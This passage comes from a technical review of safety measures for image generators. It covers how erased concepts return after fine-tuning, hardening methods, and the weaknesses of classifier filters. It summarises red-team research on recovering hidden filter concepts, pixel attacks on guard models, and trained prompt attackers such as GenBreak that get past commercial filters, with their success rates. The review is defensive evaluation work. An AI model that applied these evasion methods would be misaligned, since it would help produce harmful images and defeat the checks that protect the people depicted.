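where drift is the rise in the unsafe rate. If nothing changes, the score is 0.5, and a higher score means that fine-tuning made the generator safer. With drift in percentage points, the lowest score in the main test, 0.149 for Forget-Me-Not (FMN), is a rise of only 1.7 points, from 11.6% to 13.3%. That would be a minor problem, while the paper describes FMN's robustness as collapsing.

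The formula can't be the one behind the printed scores, though. SalUn scores 0.726, which would mean that its unsafe rate fell by about one point, but that rate was only 0.2% to begin with. MACE, which combines a direct edit of the cross-attention layers with further training, has the same problem. A different formula fits much better:

robustness = exp(−drift / 10)

Under this formula, an unchanged generator scores 1. All eleven scores match the formula to within about 0.001 if the drifts come in steps of 0.2 points (one image in 500), which is also the step size of the benchmark's safety scores. On this reading, FMN's score of 0.149 means its unsafe rate rose 19 points, from 11.6% to 30.6%, which agrees with the paper's description. The paper doesn't report unsafe rates after fine-tuning, so the last two columns of the table are reconstructions.

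| Method | Unsafe before | Robustness score | Implied rise, in points | Implied unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 6.2% | 0.980 | 0.2 | 6.4% |
| UCE | 7.4% | 0.942 | 0.6 | 8.0% |
| SalUn | 0.2% | 0.726 | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| EraseDiff | 1.2% | 0.726 | 3.2 | 4.4% |
| ESD | 6.4% | 0.684 | 3.8 | 10.2% |
| SPM | 8.0% | 0.684 | 3.8 | 11.8% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 0.657 | 4.2 | 4.6% |
| Scissorhands | 0.4% | 0.477 | 7.4 | 7.8% |
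| STEREO | 0.8% | 0.383 | 9.6 | 10.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6% | 0.159 | 18.4 | 29.0% |
| FMN | 11.6% | 0.149 | 19.0 | 30.6% |

The RECE and UCE generators changed least but weren't the safest at the end. SalUn, EraseDiff and MACE started with such low rates that they finished below RECE despite rising more. Each rate comes from 500 images, so gaps of two or three points could partly be chance. SalUn and EraseDiff also damage ordinary images more than RECE does, and EraseDiff has by far the worst image quality of the eleven. Because the robustness score measures only drift, someone choosing a method for a generator that customers will fine-tune should also look at the final rate.

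STEREO resisted prompts found by adversarial search better than nearly all its competitors, yet fine-tuning it on ordinary photographs raised its unsafe rate by almost ten percentage points. Attack tests alone can therefore miss a restriction's weakness to later fine-tuning.

### Why some methods hold better

Alam and colleagues suggest that RECE and UCE spread the restriction widely through the network, whereas FMN and AdvUnlearn depend on narrow mechanisms that a small change can bypass. This explanation doesn't fit the methods very well, because UCE and RECE edit only certain matrices in the cross-attention layers, which is a very narrow edit.

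The account of Kim, Choi and colleagues suggests another reason. UCE's formula explicitly preserves the output for a list of ordinary concepts, and RECE builds on UCE. If the edit barely disturbs ordinary pictures, reversing it would do little to improve them during fine-tuning. FMN and AdvUnlearn left more damage to repair, and fine-tuning improved FID by about 64 points for FMN and 57 for AdvUnlearn, but by only 1 for RECE and 11 for UCE.

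This can't be the whole explanation either. MACE's FID improved by less than a point, but its unsafe rate still rose by about four points. EraseDiff's FID improved by 217 points, and its unsafe rate rose by only three. The amount of damage and its location probably both matter, but the benchmark wasn't designed to separate them.

The depth of training also matters, but the scores only partly support the paper's claim that LoRA generally preserves safety better than training the whole network. LoRA did clearly better for five of the eleven methods, including STEREO, whose implied rise dropped from 9.6 points to 0.8. It did clearly worse for three, including AdvUnlearn, whose implied rise went from 18 to 24 points, and UCE, whose implied rise went from 0.6 to 2.0. Larger LoRA add-ons also did more harm. With UCE, increasing the rank, which sets the add-on's size, from 4 to 16 raised the implied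 drift from about 0.8 to 4 points.

This seems to conflict with the cartoon experiments, in which LoRA fine-tuning undid SDD at least as thoroughly as full fine-tuning did. The results may differ because the restrictions were installed differently. In one comparison on the Pokémon pictures, Kim, Choi and colleagues applied a LoRA style add-on to a generator with an ESD restriction written into its own weights, and the broad unsafe rate barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%. When the ESD restriction was itself a LoRA, the rate rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. An add-on seems to cancel another add-on more effectively than it reverses a change to the underlying weights.

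### Languages, domains and adversarial prompts

Alam and colleagues repeated the full training with translated captions, artistic pictures and medical scans, using about 5,000 image-text pairs each time. Medical scans did relatively little harm, with an implied rise of under four points for nine of the eleven methods. Translated captions were much worse for most methods. RECE's implied rise was 5.0 points with Arabic captions and 3.6 with Hindi, compared with 0.2 for English. For FMN and AdvUnlearn, the rise was about 30 points in both Arabic and Hindi.

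MACE was the exception, with an implied rise of only 0.2 points after training on Arabic captions. It had the best average over the four languages, slightly ahead of RECE. The generator's text encoder learned mainly from English, so training on other languages may force larger changes in how the network responds to text. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

The figures so far come from ordinary harmful prompts. After the English fine-tuning, the team also tested ready-made adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and ESD's robustness score was 0.020. If this score follows the same formula, ESD's unsafe rate on these prompts rose by about 39 points, ten times as much as on the ordinary harmful prompts. On the same assumption, the rate rose by about three points for RECE, which scored 0.727, and by nearly ten for UCE, which scored 0.384. Fine-tuning can therefore make a generator much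 more vulnerable to adversarial prompts even when tests with ordinary harmful prompts show only a small change.

FLUX, a newer generator, is also vulnerable. On it, ESD scored 0.682 after training on the English captions and 0.315 after training on the translated ones, nearly the same as on Stable Diffusion v1.5. UCE scored 0.910 and 0.630, respectively.

A developer can also run the erasure again after the customer's training. In a small test, this recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN. The RECE figure is hard to interpret because RECE had lost almost nothing by the benchmark's own score. For FMN, the result suggests that repeating the erasure doesn't fully restore safety.

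### Training pictures close to the removed concept

The photographs in SPQR's main test have no particular connection to the erased content. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) chose training pictures for their closeness to the erased concept. For a generator from which golf balls had been erased, they trained first on golf clubs, then on tees, driving ranges and other subjects, ending with piano keyboards. Each of the ten subjects had 50 generated pictures, and the researchers used a classifier to discard any that showed the erased object. The table gives the share of 100 test images that showed the erased concept before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all ten subjects.

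| Method | Golf balls | Dogs | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| ESD | 0% → 54% | 18% → 100% | 24% → 73% |
| MACE | 0% → 15% | 28% → 49% | 16% → 70% |
| Receler | 0% → 4% | 0% → 22% | 0% → 61% |
| UCE | 1% → 11% | 0% → 5% | Not reported |

Receler held very well for golf balls and fairly well for dogs, but not for nudity. The paper nevertheless records no revival of nudity for Receler or MACE, because it counts a revival only if the images also match their prompts nearly as closely as the original generator's do, and the images from these two methods did not. This is the wrong rule for a safety restriction, which should block nude images even when they match their prompts poorly.

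These results are much worse than SPQR's. For ESD, the rise was 49 points here and about 4 in SPQR, and for MACE it was 54 and about 4. The prompts, classifiers and definitions of unsafe all differ, but the choice of training pictures probably explains much of the gap. The cartoon experiments show the same pattern within a single study. After full fine-tuning, SDD's rate was 14.8% with Pokémon, 21.8% with Naruto and 37.8% with Danbooru, rising as the pictures looked more like human bodies. A fashion company or an art school would be a riskier customer than a hospital, even if none of them uploaded any unsafe pictures.

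Someone has to know what the developer erased to pick subjects close to it, so this is partly a test of a deliberate attacker. Data filters would do little to stop such an attacker, since every picture would pass them.

### Hardening a generator in advance

If a developer can't keep the restriction separate, the alternative is to prepare the weights for later training. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a short hardening step after erasure. They run the erased generator on prompts for concepts that look like the erased one and record the signals entering each layer. A standard decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in those signals, commonly 70%. The program then trains the generator for 100 more steps, and before each step removes the part of the update that lies along those directions:

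new update = update − update × *P*

where *P* projects onto the recorded directions. The intention is to leave later training without an easy route back to the concept.

When van Gogh's style was erased with the version of ESD that edits the layers outside cross-attention, hardening cut the highest recognition rate during fine-tuning from 71.4% to 28.6%. The study counts this as complete protection because the rate stayed below its 30% threshold for a revival. For golf balls, hardening delayed the revival from the first checkpoint to the fourth, but it made no difference at any setting when they were erased with the cross-attention version of ESD.

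Similar concepts gave better protection when the similarity was visual. Ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs protected against the return of golf balls better than tennis balls and footballs did. For nudity, that might mean using pictures of clothed people or statues, but the experiments cover only one painter and one kind of ball.

The projection can't guarantee that later fine-tuning won't undo the erasure, although Aladawi and colleagues also write that it does. It applies only to the 100 hardening steps, so the customer's own training can change the weights in any direction, and the erased golf balls did come back after fine-tuning.

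Hardening takes about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. An older defense, Meta-Unlearning, takes about two hours on much larger hardware. It simulates hostile fine-tuning in advance and makes related harmless abilities break down if someone tries to retrain the erased concept. This makes the attack less rewarding, but a customer with an innocent reason to train on a related concept may also lose those abilities. ResAlign, a 2025 method, is also meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues cite it among the work that documented the problem, but it isn't one of the eleven methods they tested.

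Two of these studies also report different results for UCE before fine-tuning, on the same version of Stable Diffusion. George and colleagues found 1% golf balls and 31% van Gogh, while Aladawi and colleagues found 80% golf balls and 11% van Gogh and suspect that their UCE settings were the cause. A developer should therefore measure how well the restriction works on its own generator before considering how long it will last.

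### The same problem in language models

Researchers first noticed in chatbots that fine-tuning can weaken a restriction already in place. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning easily weakens the refusals of well-aligned language models, even when the new data are harmless. In their summary of that study, Kim, Choi and colleagues call the harmless case the most worrying of its three levels of risk. Qi and colleagues proposed mixing safety examples into the customer's data, but it is unclear how to choose them.

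Many more defenses for language models have appeared since then, and several resemble those for images. Some add a safety component back after fine-tuning, much as Modular LoRA does, and others block updates in directions that matter for safety. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that freezing individual weights is inefficient because the information behind a refusal is spread over many of them. They rewrite each layer's weights in new coordinates, derived from the model's activity on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then freeze the 10% of coordinates that most affect refusals and train the rest normally.

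After plain fine-tuning, a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B had an average harm score of 53.8 (lower is safer) across direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing the most safety-relevant tenth of the ordinary weights reduced the score to 34.0, and freezing half of them reduced it to 18.4. Freezing a tenth of the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7, a substantial improvement, though the model still wasn't close to refusing everything.

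A handful of examples can restore a chatbot's refusals after fine-tuning has weakened them, as the experiments with one, ten and 50 examples showed, so a provider can easily repair the model after every update. An image generator with erased concepts may instead need the whole erasure procedure again, and for FMN even that restored only part of the lost erasure.

### A restriction kept outside the weights

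Work on concept erasure often treats external safeguards as the weaker option. *HOSE* (2026) describes filters and data cleaning as surface-level patches that users can get around with clever prompts or fine-tuning. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a restriction inside the weights can be just as superficial. Whether an external safeguard works better depends on who trains the generator and who runs it afterward.

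A service that both trains and runs a customer's model could use censored sampling, which keeps its restriction in a separate reward model that training the generator cannot alter. As in Modular LoRA, the style add-on has no safety add-on to cancel. After training on Danbooru, the unrestricted generator showed exposed bodies in 52.5% of images. If censored sampling cut the odds 25-fold, as it did for stray text, the rate would be about 4%, compared with 37.8% for the full version of SDD.

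That estimate assumes that the reward model recognizes nude drawings as reliably as nude photographs. It might not, because it was trained on the old generator's pictures, and nobody has labeled the new generator's. If it misclassified half of the nude drawings as allowed, the odds would fall by only about half and the rate would be about 36%, no real improvement on SDD. NudeNet, which was trained on far more data than a few hundred labels, already does worse on painterly images than on photographs.

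Unfamiliar pictures can also cause over-blocking. With the settings used for Stable Diffusion, five ratings of 0.99 leave a harmless picture 82% of its original weight, but five ratings of 0.9 leave it only 12%. If the reward models rate harmless cartoons slightly lower than harmless photographs, guidance will push the generator away from the style the customer paid for. Nobody has published an experiment on either effect, though it would require only an existing reward model and a generator fine-tuned on a public cartoon set.

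Needing only a few hundred labels is an advantage at this point, because the provider can generate that many pictures from the customer's finished model, have someone label them, and retrain the reward model. Repairing a restriction in the weights requires running the erasure again and checking that it hasn't damaged what the customer taught the model.

None of this helps once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can leave the reward model out. Kim, Choi and colleagues make the same point about Stable Diffusion's built-in filter. They add that a malicious user could fine-tune on harmful pictures, including kinds the model had never seen, and they consider this outside a developer's control. Removing a restriction in the weights does take fine-tuning, but if a few Pokémon pictures can weaken one by accident, someone trying to remove it should need only a short training run.

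The same paper mentions a result withheld for ethical reasons. After fine-tuning on photographs of one person's face, a restricted generator could produce nude images of that person. Personalizing a model with someone's face is among the most popular uses of fine-tuning, and the photographs can be innocent, so a provider that screens only the uploads would see nothing wrong.

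## Classifier filters in laboratory tests and deployed services

A classifier filter checks the prompt, the finished image, or both, without changing the generator. Yoon and colleagues compared guidance with rejection sampling, which was a small filter of this kind. Anyone running downloaded weights can switch a filter off, so its robustness matters mainly on hosted services.

Prompt filters range from lists of forbidden words to large language models that read the whole request. Word lists take little compute, but they block some harmless prompts and miss some harmful ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *GenBreak* that some image services react even to "stars visible to the naked eye".

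### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion's own image filter relies on CLIP, whose vectors for a picture and a matching caption, called embeddings, point in similar directions. The filter stores 17 embeddings, each computed from a short phrase for something sexual. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the new image's embedding and each stored one, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It blacks out the image if

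cos(image, concept *i*) > threshold *i*

for any of the 17 concepts. Three more embeddings represent depictions of children. If the image is close to any of those, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds and so blocks more readily. Adding a concept to such a filter takes only a phrase and a threshold, though someone should check the threshold on real images.

The filter's developers published the embeddings of 17 phrases but not the phrases themselves. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered 15 of the phrases exactly and found close matches for the other two. All of them concerned sex or nudity, which explained why violence and gore passed freely. The extra protection for children didn't help with violence either, because it only lowered the thresholds for sexual content.

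The filter also missed sexual content in busy scenes. CLIP summarizes the whole picture in one vector, so unrelated details move that vector away from the forbidden concept. In an idealized case where a picture contains *k* unrelated elements of equal strength, the cosine between its vector and that of any one element is 1/√*k*, or 0.5 for four elements. Rando and colleagues changed only the prompts, which they wrote by hand, and one prompt got explicit images past the filter about half the time. They gave no overall success rate.

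False alarms were easy to find. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt specified Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to one of the stored concepts.

These are faults of a filter from 2022, and later filters cover far more than nudity. But they still depend on a pretrained encoder, which is a weakness. *SafetyPairs* (2025) contains more than 3,000 pairs of closely matched images, one safe and one unsafe, and finds that an encoder can represent both images in a pair similarly. If a filter is a small classifier on top of such an encoder, extra labels will do little to help it distinguish images that the encoder barely separates.

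### Errors on real and generated images

Qu and colleagues compared eight image classifiers, including three general vision-language models. The table shows six of the eight. The F1 scores are for sexual images. The last column covers all kinds of images and gives the share of correctly classified images that a classifier still got right after a white-box attacker altered the pixels.

| Classifier | Type | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images | Still correct after pixel attack, real / AI-generated |
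|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | CLIP with stored concepts | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| NSFW_Detector | CLIP with a small classifier trained on real images | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP with a small classifier trained on AI-generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| LLaVA | Vision-language model | 0.674 | 0.866 | 71.2% / 58.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Vision-language model | 0.796 | 0.757 | 47.2% / 56.5% |
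| GPT-4V | Commercial vision-language model | 0.866 | 0.827 | Not tested |

Classifiers trained on real photographs did worse on generated images, and the one trained on generated images did worse on real ones. To find out why, the team turned correctly classified real images into paintings or arranged them in grids. Both changes generally lowered the accuracy of three classifiers trained on real images, and stronger changes lowered it more. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple image transformations still break modern AI-based moderation.

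Sexual content is one of the easier categories to detect. For hateful images, the classifier Q16 had the best F1 score, at only 0.533. It missed 30.6% of hateful images and flagged 16.6% of safe ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% of hateful images but flagged 42.5% of safe ones. Both missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed neo-Nazi tattoos or a well-known antisemitic caricature, so combining the two would not have caught everything.

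These classifiers all predate 2025. Newer filters are mostly vision-language models trained specifically for moderation. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained the *LlavaGuard* models, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on images that human experts had labeled with a rating, a category and a reason. The operator can change the written policy without retraining the model. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google filter with 4 billion parameters, trained partly on images that an automated pipeline made deliberately difficult. Both teams report better accuracy than competing filters, but those results only measure accuracy on benchmarks. Even a filter trained on difficult images still needs to be tested against someone who adapts to it.

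### Small changes to the pixels

In the pixel attack of Qu and colleagues, the attacker knew the classifier's weights and tried to reverse correct verdicts in either direction. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, in up to 100 steps. Under this attack, the filters built on CLIP were wrong almost every time. Random noise of the same size changed few verdicts, so the errors came from optimizing the pixel changes.

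The general vision-language models held up better, but this result probably overstates their robustness, because larger pixel changes have since defeated similar models trained as guards. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that in Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, the share of harmful content the model misclassified rose from 21% to 70% when pixels could change by about 3% of their range. Meta had trained that guard on tens of thousands of examples, so a large training set doesn't prevent the problem.

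Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless photographs so that guard models would block them, which could disrupt a service whose customers upload such pictures. The attacker had the guard's weights, could change pixel values by up to 6% of their range and ran 2,000 optimization steps, but didn't know what text a user would later submit with the picture. Across four guards, including Llama Guard 3 Vision and a version of LlavaGuard, the attack succeeded 76% to 86% of the time.

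Almost none of the unmodified photographs triggered a block, but Shi and colleagues had already removed pictures and prompts that did, so this result doesn't measure the ordinary false-alarm rate. Simple defenses helped only a little. With the smaller 3% limit, the attack on Llama Guard succeeded in 78.4% of cases without a defense, 71.2% after JPEG compression and 61.4% after smoothing.

Pictures altered to trigger one guard triggered another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, so keeping the guard's weights private should help considerably. It may help less if the guard is a small private classifier on top of a public encoder, as a filter trained on few labels is likely to be. The attack works partly by moving a picture's representation in the encoder closer to those of unsafe pictures, and an attacker can do that without knowing the small classifier.

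Pixel attacks apply most directly to services that accept uploaded images. In an ordinary text-to-image service, the user can't alter the image before the filter checks it, and has to find a prompt whose output the filter misclassifies. A filter can therefore fail every pixel test and still be useful against users who can only write prompts, so its resistance to them needs to be tested separately.

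### Attacks on complete filter stacks

In one such test, GenBreak, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to write readable prompts that pass the filters and produce harmful images. They trained it against open generators protected by two prompt filters and Stable Diffusion's image filter. During training, the attacker had access to images even when a filter had blocked them, but not to the weights of the generator or the filters.

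Against Stable Diffusion 2.1 with this protection, 60.8% of the nudity prompts from GenBreak, a trained attacker, got through and produced an image that automatic judges rated harmful. The rates were 89.7% for violence and 84.6% for hate. Five earlier attacks reached at most 4.6% for nudity. Prompts from one of these, CRT, usually produced explicit images but nearly always contained explicit words, and the filters stopped almost all of them.

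The high rates for violence and hate also have a simpler explanation. The stack's only image filter checked for sexual content, so once a prompt had passed, no filter checked the resulting image for violence or hate.

The team then sent 100 prompts per category to each of three commercial services, one attempt per prompt. It knew nothing about their filters and couldn't see blocked images. In the table, "returned" is the share of prompts for which the service delivered an image, and "harmful" is the share for which it delivered an image rated harmful. CRT's prompts, which are worded more explicitly, are included for comparison.

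| Service and content | CRT, returned | CRT, harmful | GenBreak, returned | GenBreak, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.Ai, nudity | 2% | 0% | 80% | 70% |
| fal.ai, nudity | 55% | 22% | 42% | 30% |
| Stability AI, nudity | 60% | 0% | 95% | 47% |
| Leonardo.Ai, violence | 64% | 55% | 83% | 67% |
| fal.ai, violence | 99% | 74% | 100% | 80% |
| Leonardo.Ai, hate | 61% | 38% | 96% | 65% |
| fal.ai, hate | 100% | 90% | 100% | 75% |

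Leonardo.Ai's nudity protection depended on wording, since it stopped 98% of the explicit prompts but only 20% of the disguised ones. fal.ai returned an image for every hateful request, and the explicit prompts succeeded more often than GenBreak's. The service may have had no filter for hateful content, so the 75% "attack success rate" does not necessarily mean that a filter was defeated. Stability AI didn't check for violence or hate at the time, so the team left those categories out of its tests.

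At GenBreak's lowest success rate, 30%, a user would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. The rates may be somewhat too high, because the same detectors supplied the reward during training and scored the results. They also apply to the services as they were in 2025.

Prompt filters remain vulnerable even when they judge the meaning of a request instead of its individual words. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, attacked language models used as filters of this kind. The attacker had no access to the models' weights and could only change the prompt, but could try repeatedly, using the filter's verdict and any explanation it returned. The attack eventually got 99.0% of blocked requests past the safety model ShieldLM, 97.0% past GPT-4.1 and 83.5% past DeepSeek-V3.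 An older attack that swaps individual words got 8.9% past ShieldLM.

These figures are for the prompt filter alone, and getting past it doesn't guarantee a harmful picture. But Chen and colleagues checked that the images still matched the original requests, and they also report successes against image filters and the commercial generator DALL·E 3. Their analysis shows that prompt filters are vulnerable because the filter and the generator represent prompts differently. Rewriting made the prompts look safe in the filter's internal representation but hardly changed them in the generator's.

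A service can make this harder without new labels by withholding the reason for a refusal, limiting repeated attempts and closing the accounts of users who keep probing. The study left rate limits and account abuse out of its threat model, so its results don't show how much those measures would help.

### Filters trained on a few hundred labels

The best evidence that a small number of labels can train a useful filter comes from advertising. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google trained language models to recognize ads that break its policies, such as clickbait. A language model first sorts a very large set of ads into violations and harmless ads, making many mistakes. Software then groups similar ads within each set and finds groups that overlap. From these it picks pairs of very similar ads that the model labeled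 differently and sends them to experts.

Roughly half the expert verdicts go into training and the rest into evaluation, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Google stopped after five or six rounds, when the models no longer improved. The table compares the results with those of models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. It reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

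| Model and task | Crowdsourced labels | Selected expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with about 450 training examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. The smaller model didn't improve, but having far fewer labels didn't make it worse. A pair of experts rated each example, so training probably used 500 to 900 individual verdicts, not counting those for evaluation.

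Kappa is easier to understand as a percentage of agreement. If the model and an expert each mark 40% of the test ads as violations, they would agree on 52% by chance. A kappa of 0.56 then means they agree on 79% of ads, and 0.38 means 70%, while two experts agree on about 90%. The filters therefore fall well short of the experts who taught them, though these are difficult borderline ads and agreement on ordinary ads is probably much higher.

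The improvement cannot be credited entirely to the choice of examples. The experts were also much more consistent than the crowd, whose labels matched theirs with kappas of only 0.59 and 0.41, and about 40% of the selected examples were violations, compared with 5% of the crowdsourced ones. Krause and Chang say labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourcing reliably. The test ads came from the same selection process as the training ads, which may favor models trained on ads selected that way.

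The post reports no test against adversaries. The selection process may also share the blind spot that Silcock and Löwe measured, because it picks only ads near the boundary between the model's two labels. No expert will see a new kind of violation that the model confidently labels harmless, unless a similar ad has the opposite label.

The MultiHeaded image classifier was trained on only 800 generated images, yet it did much better on generated sexual images than NudeNet, which had 160,000 labeled images (F1 scores of 0.815 and 0.596). It was also more robust on average across the perturbations that Qu and colleagues tried. They credit the pretraining of CLIP, which MultiHeaded uses, since NudeNet was trained from scratch. So the number of labels doesn't determine robustness to pixel changes, although the strongest attack defeated both classifiers almost completely.

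A small classifier's score on images like its training data can overstate how well it works on other images. Qu and colleagues trained two versions of a filter on about 8,000 labeled images. A set of simple classifiers built on CLIP scored 0.859 on held-out images from the same collection, and a fine-tuned LLaVA scored 0.844. On five outside collections, the simple classifiers averaged 0.752 and LLaVA averaged 0.836. This is a good reason for a developer with only a few hundred labels to start from a larger pretrained model and test it on images from other sources.

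### Repairing a filter after it fails

A filter's owner can change it without retraining the generator, and so can respond quickly when someone finds a way past it. The quickest repair is probably a new written rule. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that compares ad images with written descriptions, much as Stable Diffusion's filter compares images with stored concepts. People and language models write and refine the descriptions together, and a new policy doesn't require a large labeled set. This approach suits failures that someone can describe in words, but like Stable Diffusion's filter, it depends on the encoder placing the description and the picture close together.

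If a failure is hard to describe, the owner can use examples. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a filter for Google's search ads, starting with a small set of ads that people had marked as offensive. Software linked each ad to others with similar images or landing pages, spread the "offensive" label along the links, and used the ads it reached to find borderline cases. The researchers trained a large "teacher" model on several thousand human labels for such cases. The teacher then labeled millions of further examples, and a much smaller "student" model trained on those examples does the filtering.

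In a live comparison, the student reduced the number of offensive pairings of a search and an ad by more than 80% compared with an older filter, with no increase in false alarms. Another Gemini model judged the results, so some errors it shared with the teacher may have gone undetected. On disputed cases, though, a panel of policy experts had sided with this judge more often than with individual specialists. The system retrains periodically on fresh data and monitors its scores for sudden shifts.

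This is evidence about ordinary traffic. Kumar and colleagues report no test in which an attacker adapts to the updated filter, and the published abstract of Li and colleagues does not mention one. Spreading labels between similar items should work well against copies of a known attack, but less well against an attack that looks new, because nothing may link it to the examples already labeled.

An update can also stop the observed attack but block many harmless requests, as happened when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo against past-tense requests. But a filter's owner can withdraw a bad update without having damaged the generator.

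### What a deployed service can show

Tests of commercial services include the protections that users actually face, which makes them more realistic than experiments on a bare generator. They are much less useful for explaining why a restriction held or failed. For a single request, the chance of a harmful result is

chance that the prompt passes × chance that the generator draws the content × chance that the image passes

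where each chance depends on the request having got that far. An outsider usually sees only the final result. GenBreak's nudity prompts illustrate the problem. Fal.ai returned images for 42% of them, and 71% of those images were harmful. Stability AI returned images for 95%, but only 49% were harmful. Fal.ai's filters therefore seem to have done more of the work there, while at Stability AI the generator often failed to draw what the attacker wanted.

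The difference matters if a company later changes one part of its service. Suppose that two services each produce harmful images for 30% of test prompts. One blocks 70% of the prompts and draws the rest faithfully, while the other blocks nothing but has a generator that draws the harmful content for only 30% of them. A customer's fine-tuning could remove the second service's protection completely and leave the first's intact, but someone who saw only the overall rate couldn't predict this.

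The same applies to system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a model. From a figure for the complete service, a buyer can learn how often it failed on the tested prompts. The buyer can't learn whether a filter, a trained refusal or the choice of training pictures prevented other failures unless the developer also reports results with each layer switched off. A low failure rate also means little unless the developer reports how many attempts testers made per prompt and whether they adapted their prompts after a refusal.

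Incidents provide even less information about rates. Qu and colleagues point to the sexually explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift that spread online in January 2024. This case shows that people could make such images and that the harm was real. But ten leaked images could come from a thousand attempts or ten million, and the public doesn't see failed attempts or successful ones that nobody posted. Publicized incidents also overrepresent famous victims, and a service with more users can have more incidents even if its filters are better.

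Companies could publish much of what is missing. Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that every deployed safety system should have a public, regularly updated account of its limits and known failures, like those kept for software vulnerabilities. They made the point partly about OpenAI, which had described its DALL·E filter in general terms without listing the concepts it blocked. A useful account would also give how many requests each layer stopped and how many of those a human reviewer considered harmless.

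### Running costs and false alarms

Every filter adds a model that has to run on each request. When Qu and colleagues classified 1,000 images with GPT-4V, each image took about 3 seconds and cost about 2 cents. The model's overall F1 score varied from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on how they worded the question. Prices have fallen a great deal since, but *SafeVision* (2025) still describes the largest vision-language models as too slow and costly for filtering at scale, and small ones as often worse than traditional classifiers.

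Google's search-ad filter shows how little computing power a specialized model can need. Its student model runs on roughly 100 processors and 10 AI chips, in a system that handles about 100 billion search-ad pairs per day. Filtering an image generator's output is harder because every picture is new, so the filter can't reuse work from earlier requests. But generating a picture already takes dozens of passes through a large network, so one pass through a small classifier adds little computation. Censored sampling, by contrast, has to run its reward models at every denoising step.

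False alarms are often the larger problem. Suppose 1% of the images on a service are hateful, and Q16 and GPT-4V have the same error rates as in the benchmark. Out of 10,000 images, Q16 would block 69 of the 100 hateful ones and about 1,640 harmless ones. GPT-4V would block 86 hateful images and about 4,200 harmless ones. The benchmark exaggerates the problem because its images came from searches for unsafe terms, and its safe images are harder to classify than everyday pictures. Still, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, either filter would block more harmless images than hateful ones.

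The advertising filter blocks only about one offer in 10,000. Its false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that, since the blocked offers include any blocked by mistake. Earlier checks make this low rate possible by removing most of the obvious violations, and Kumar and colleagues warn that a serious failure in those checks could overwhelm the filter.

As with failure rates, supporting a claim that a filter blocks at most one in 10,000 harmless images takes a test on about 30,000 of them with no blocks. People don't have to inspect every image if the source is trusted to contain only harmless ones, but it has to include the medical pictures, swimwear and paintings that a filter is most likely to block by mistake.
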